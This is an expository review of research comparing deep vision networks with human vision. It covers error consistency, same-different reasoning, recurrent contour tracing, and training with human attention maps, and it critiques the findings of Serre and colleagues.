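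Finally, Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could, and networks lost 10–12% in accuracy. Serre suspected that researchers, over years of competition, had in effect tuned their networks to the old test set by keeping whatever design choices raised scores on it. If so, the most successful networks should have lost much of their lead on the new pictures, but Recht and colleagues found that their lead grew. They concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. Serre's explanation therefore looks wrong, but the result still supports his broader complaint, since people would hardly notice the difference that reduced the networks' accuracy so much.

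### Do people and networks now fail on the same pictures?

Equal accuracy leaves open whether the errors match. To measure this, researchers use error consistency,

$$\kappa = \frac{a - e}{1 - e},$$

where $a$ is the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and $e$ is the share expected by chance. If both get 80% right, chance alone gives $e = 0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. Should they in fact agree on 80% of the images, $\kappa$ is $0.12/0.32$, or about 0.38. In the 2021 tests, even the best networks reached only about half the consistency that people had with one another.

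Wolff and colleagues narrowed this gap in 2026 by blurring the test images before giving them to the network, without retraining it. The table shows their results. Shape bias is the share of shape-or-texture decisions that follow shape.

| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
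| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| The same network with blurred images | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Imagen held the previous record, which some researchers attributed to its being trained to generate images. Wolff and colleagues point out that Imagen also shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail much as blurring does.

The shape figure is less impressive than it looks, because blurring destroys texture and leaves little but shape to go by. Blurring may also have raised error consistency partly by lowering the network's accuracy to the human level, since observers with very different accuracies cannot share most of their errors. But there is a good independent reason for the blur, which is that people saw these pictures for only 200 milliseconds, and human vision is poor at fine detail in that time. A filter based on measurements of human sensitivity to detail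 in such brief viewing raised error consistency to 0.365, almost as much as the best blur did.

The original comparison had therefore given the network detail that people could not use. Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues had relayed a warning about this kind of mismatch in *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* (2021). A fair test may have to give the network the same limits as people.

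Averages can mislead here as well. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) grouped the same distortions by how difficult people found them. At the most extreme levels, people were guessing and barely agreed with one another, so those images could not be used to test whether a network was human-like. CNNs made more human-like errors than vision transformers under moderate distortion, but less human-like errors under severe distortion. Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, did well in both conditions. No model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with one another, though Xu and colleagues did not try blurring the images first.

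Researchers can also compare where people and models direct their attention. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) compared the gaze of 49 people as they described photographs with the weight that four captioning models put on each part of the image. The agreement between the models' weighting and people's gaze was 47–89% of the agreement between one person's gaze and another's.

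The best score overstates how closely the models' attention resembled people's. People concentrated on the equivalent of about 18 to 26 of the 196 patches in an image, while the two best-matching models spread their attention almost evenly over 195. They could still score well because the measure depends only on how a map ranks locations, not on the size of the differences between them. The other two models had sharper maps, but their peaks matched people's less well. On one of the two tasks, an older program that simply marks visually distinctive regions did about as well as the best of the four.

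## Do networks need mechanisms taken from the brain?

Serre's best evidence that CNNs lack a computation comes from the same–different task, in which a viewer decides whether two shapes in an image are identical. The shapes are often unfamiliar, and the task requires no knowledge of objects. Newborn ducklings can learn a version of it from a single example, but Serre wrote that CNNs appeared unable to learn it from millions of examples.

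### Same or different?

Serre relied mainly on work from his own laboratory. Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018), in *Not-So-CLEVR*, began with the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test, a set of 23 puzzles made of simple closed curves. In each puzzle, the network must separate images that obey a hidden rule from images that do not. Some rules concern position, such as that the largest of three shapes lies between the other two, and others concern sameness. The researchers trained nine small CNNs, with two to six convolutional layers, on a million images per puzzle. The networks learned many of the positional rules but did consistently worse on sameness. The best network did no better than chance on the hardest puzzle, in which one shape is a mirror image of the other, although people work out that rule from about six examples.

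But the puzzles differ in more than their rules. Some contain two shapes and others three, so Kim and colleagues built a second test that used the same images for both kinds of question. Each image contained two small squares of random black and white pixels. A network had to learn to tell either whether the squares matched or whether they were arranged horizontally or vertically. The positional question was easy at every setting. The sameness question became harder as the image grew from 30 to 180 pixels across and the squares stayed the same size. With images more than 60 pixels across, more than half the training runs on the sameness question never rose above chance, even after 20 million images. Enlarging the squares made no clear difference.

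This is a clue to how the networks solved the task. A square of $m \times m$ black or white pixels has $2^{m^2}$ possible patterns, so widening it from 3 pixels to 7 raises the number from 512 to over 500 trillion. The networks could not have solved the task by memorising that many patterns. Kim and colleagues think they learned "subtraction templates", filters that subtract one region of the image from another so that identical squares cancel out. Such a template works for any pattern but only for one arrangement of the squares. With squares 4 pixels wide, one square can lie in about 2,700 positions relative to the other in the smallest image, and in about 125,000 in the largest.

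They also tested a relational network, a CNN with an extra module that compares every pair of locations in its last layer. They trained it to judge sameness using 11 of the 12 combinations of two shapes and six colours, then tested it on the twelfth. It reached about 90% accuracy in training but stayed at chance on the left-out combination, such as cyan squares, even though its training included cyan circles and green squares. Serre's review describes this as training on millions of examples and testing on a novel set of objects, which makes the failure sound worse than it was. The hundreds of thousands of training examples covered only 11 combinations, and training on so few does little to make a network learn a general rule.

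Finally, the researchers separated the squares for the network. They put each square into its own image, in its original position, ran both images through copies of the same CNN and passed the results to a single classifier. This system learned the task within 5 million examples at every image size. Kim and colleagues concluded that the network could easily compare objects but struggled to separate them. Brains separate objects through attention and perceptual grouping, and imaging studies link visual puzzles of this kind to working memory. A viewer who attends to one object, remembers it and moves on to the next needs no stored template for each arrangement. The researchers therefore proposed that abstract visual reasoning depends on such feedback mechanisms.

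The experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second. A feedforward network can evidently compare objects once they have been separated. But the researchers separated the objects by hand, so the experiment doesn't show whether a network needs feedback to do this.

### What larger networks learned

Funke and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on all 23 puzzles and showed that a bigger feedforward network could learn them. But its success may have been narrow. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues, 2023) reports that Puebla and Bowers found in 2022 that CNNs pretrained on ImageNet could judge new shapes, but only in images similar to those used in training.

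Tartaglini and colleagues used a stricter test, in which they trained networks on one kind of object and tested them on others. Starting from random weights, both ResNet-50 and a vision transformer stayed at chance on squiggles like those in the original puzzles. The researchers then started from versions pretrained with CLIP, a method that learns to match images with their captions, on 400 million image-caption pairs. The table gives the median accuracy over five training runs.

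| Pretrained network | Trained on | Squiggles | Handwritten characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Squiggles | 97.7% | 82.9% | 86.9% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Photographs | 50.1% | 59.3% | 93.4% | 97.3% |
| Vision transformer | Squiggles | 99.6% | 97.7% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
| Vision transformer | Photographs | 50.0% | 68.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

Training on squiggles worked best, probably because squiggles have no colour or texture to compare. When two objects had the same colour and texture but different shapes, a transformer trained on coloured shapes called them "same" 89% of the time, compared with 2% for one trained on plain grey shapes. The pretrained transformers also got 80–90% right on realistic 3D scenes, where copies of an object could face different ways and so did not match pixel by pixel. The result is not completely reliable, since one of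 the five runs on squiggles generalised much less well.

Lepori and colleagues, including Serre, looked inside such transformers in 2024. They found that early layers compare whole objects directly, however far apart the objects are. The mechanism that makes this possible is self-attention. Each patch $i$ of the image has two lists of numbers, a query $q_i$ and a key $k_i$, both of length $d$. The share of information that patch $i$ takes from patch $j$ is

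$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}.$$

The product $q_i \cdot k_j$ measures how well the query and key match, and the calculation is the same at any distance. A network that can do this should not need a separate template for each arrangement.

Serre was therefore partly right, because a computation that standard CNNs lack did help. But self-attention runs in a single feedforward pass, with no working memory or feedback. The transformer also failed on squiggles when it wasn't pretrained, and pretraining raised even the mostly convolutional ResNet's accuracy above 80% on unfamiliar kinds of object. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that pretraining may help because of the number and variety of the images, or because the captions include phrases such as "two of".

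### Depth through time

Serre considered several remedies in 2019. One was external memory. Some networks had learned to read from and write to a separate store, which he thought was closer to the brain than designs that mix storage with control. Another was to train networks to attend to the parts of an image that people find important. He also argued for recurrence, noting that the deepest CNNs probably already had more layers than the visual system. If brains still do more with a difficult image when they have longer to look, they may gain depth by reusing the same circuits.

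In *Beyond the feedforward sweep*, Kreiman and Serre explain how the two kinds of depth are related. A recurrent layer that updates $N$ times does the same computation as a feedforward network with $N + 1$ layers that share the same weights, so a deep enough feedforward network can compute anything a recurrent one can. But recurrence needs fewer neurons, less wiring and less energy, and it lets the brain stop early on an easy image or continue on a hard one. Kreiman and Serre cite the animal-recognition experiment by Eberhardt and colleagues as evidence of this, although the experiment's control with longer response times gives the idea little support.

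In *Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units* (2018), Linsley, Kim and colleagues tested recurrence on a contour-tracing task called Pathfinder. Each image contains two long dashed curves, several short distracting ones and two white circles. The network must decide whether the circles lie on the same curve. It can't tell from a small patch of the image, because the dashes look alike everywhere. The researchers made three versions of the task, with curves of 6, 9 and 14 dashes.

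They built a network with a single recurrent layer, modelled on the horizontal connections between neurons within one area of the visual cortex. At each step, every unit receives inhibition and then excitation from its neighbours, and the layer mixes the result with its previous activity. Leaving out a scaling factor, the update is

$$h_t = (1 - g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t\,\tilde{h}_t,$$

where $h_t$ is the activity after step $t$, $\tilde{h}_t$ is the newly computed activity, and $g_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of it to use. Dashes that line up can strengthen each other, while inhibition damps the clutter. The connections extend only seven units in each direction, so activity has to spread along a curve over several steps. The network needed four steps for the shortest curves, six for the middle length and eight for the longest. People also take longer when the circles are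 further apart along a curve.

With eight steps, the recurrent network's accuracy hardly fell as the curves got longer. Feedforward networks with a single processing layer were at chance on both longer versions, and ResNets with 18 and 50 layers failed to solve the whole challenge. A ResNet with 152 layers succeeded but had nearly 1,000 times as many weights as the recurrent network. Three CNNs designed to label every pixel of an image also succeeded, with 200 to 400 times as many weights, and one of them learned almost as quickly as the recurrent network.

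Recurrence is therefore an efficient solution to Pathfinder but not a necessary one. Comparing networks by their number of weights also somewhat overstates its efficiency, because a recurrent network reuses the same weights at every step. The number of weights does not measure how much computation each network performs.

### "Truly intelligent seeing machines"

Serre forecast that such machines would probably need new components, not just better tuning of the existing ones. Taken literally, this did fairly well, since vision transformers became popular soon afterwards and self-attention was a real addition to the standard CNN. But self-attention was not new, as language researchers had introduced the transformer in 2017, and afterwards networks mostly just got larger. In their 2025 paper, Linsley and colleagues write that networks now rival or surpass people on benchmarks of vision, language,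 reasoning and planning, and attribute nearly all of this progress to larger networks and more data. That is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the forecast, because Serre expected much less from optimisation.

These advances seem to have owed little directly to neuroscience. Self-attention shares a name with a function of the brain, but Serre had already noted that attention in networks was very limited compared with the range of processes that primates use. Vision transformers also largely do without the alternating filtering and pooling that CNNs took from models of the cortex. Psychology did contribute a test, Pathfinder, which engineers adopted for models that process long sequences. *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* (2024) describes versions in which a model receives the image pixel by pixel, as a sequence of 1,024 or about 16,000 values.

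Hardware also affected which ideas spread. Transformers suit graphics processors, which do many calculations at once, whereas a recurrent network has to finish one step before it starts the next. Linsley and colleagues acknowledge that brain-inspired designs have been hard to scale for reasons like this. Transformers succeeded partly because they fit the hardware, so their success is weaker evidence than it seems that vision doesn't need recurrence.

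### From circuits to training

Serre's own emphasis changed after the review. His laboratory had collected the human ClickMe maps for comparison with networks, and it then began to use them for training. In 2022 Fel, Linsley, Serre and a colleague introduced Harmonization, which adds a penalty to the usual cost of a wrong label. In outline,

$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{label}} + \lambda\, D(M_{\text{network}}, M_{\text{people}}),$$

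where $D$ measures the difference between the network's feature importance map and the human one, and $\lambda$ sets how much that difference matters. Take a photograph of a hare on grass. People look almost entirely at the animal's head, but one vision transformer relied on the grass. Ordinary training does not discourage this as long as the label is right, whereas Harmonization makes it costly.

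According to Linsley and colleagues, harmonised networks made more human-like decisions, responded to adversarial attacks more as people do, and fitted recordings from IT significantly better. They also matched the human maps better, as expected, because the training rewarded this. The improved fit to IT is more informative, since the maps contain no neural data.

In *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, Linsley and Serre (2023) used this result to answer Bowers and colleagues, whom they read as blaming network architecture. They agreed that mechanisms inspired by neuroscience had improved networks, and cited several of their own. But they attributed the mismatch with human vision to training data and objectives, because adding ClickMe data had reduced the mismatch.

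This does not rule out an architectural cause, since a good enough training signal might compensate for a missing mechanism. ClickMe also trains a network on the judgements of adults who can already see, which no infant receives. In 2025 Linsley and colleagues accepted that matching such maps was not the final goal, and that researchers needed to find the principles that make vision human-like. They proposed training networks on experience more like an infant's, with moving scenes and objects seen from many angles. Software that reconstructs scenes in 3D could generate huge amounts of this material. Networks would also need new training objectives, and Linsley and Serre had suggested learning to predict what comes next. Earlier attempts with first-person video had brought little benefit, which they thought might be because the datasets were small.

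The 2025 paper also suggests that large networks with the right data and objectives might learn the strategies that researchers had tried to build in by hand. It suggests that training such networks could be a better way to understand vision than designing small recurrent ones. This is a considerable change from the review's call for additional computations. Linsley and colleagues still value recurrence where data are scarce, and they find it hard to imagine how the layout of neurons across the cortex could emerge without being built in.

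Their proposal is a reasonable bet, but their own analysis gives it little support. Among the most accurate networks, the diversity of the training data did not explain which ones fitted the brain better. They hope a kind of data nobody has yet used on a large scale will give a different result. Kar's 2026 finding that networks trained to predict video matched IT most closely is somewhat encouraging.

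### How much has to be built in?

Two other studies from 2026 hold the architecture fixed and vary the objective. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, a group that includes Serre, trained networks on a mixture of two goals. The first is to predict the label $y$ of an image $x$, and the second is to learn which images are likely to occur at all. Both follow from the identity

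$$\log p(x, y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x),$$

and the researchers varied the weight on each term. On all six of their comparisons with people, which included judgements of gloss, reliance on shape and agreement with ClickMe maps, a mixture did better than either goal alone.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only two of the 11 versions they trained were extremes. If chance determined which version did best, the best one would avoid both extremes on all six tests about 30% of the time. The best mixtures were often close to half and half, which is more persuasive.

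In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) changed only the labels. They used a pretrained network to divide the ImageNet photographs into between 2 and 64 broad groups, and trained new networks to tell them apart. With as few as eight groups, the new networks fitted macaque IT and the human ventral stream at least as well as networks trained on the usual 1,000 categories. They also matched people's choices of the odd one out among three objects better than any other model tested, including CLIP and the vision transformer DINOv3. The pretrained network had learned from much more detailed information, but broad categories chosen by hand gave similar results. Groups based on raw pixel statistics did not work.

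These results favour Serre's later view, at least for the later stages of vision. The case for built-in structure is stronger where learning is fast or the processing is early. Tartaglini and colleagues point out that infants under a year old can generalise sameness from fewer than ten examples, whereas their transformer needed thousands, even after pretraining on 400 million captioned images. Evolution presumably supplies some of what the transformer had to get from pretraining. For early processing, Mehta and Bonner found that the network that best matched macaque V1 was untrained. They attribute this to convolution and pooling, the two components that came from models of the visual cortex.
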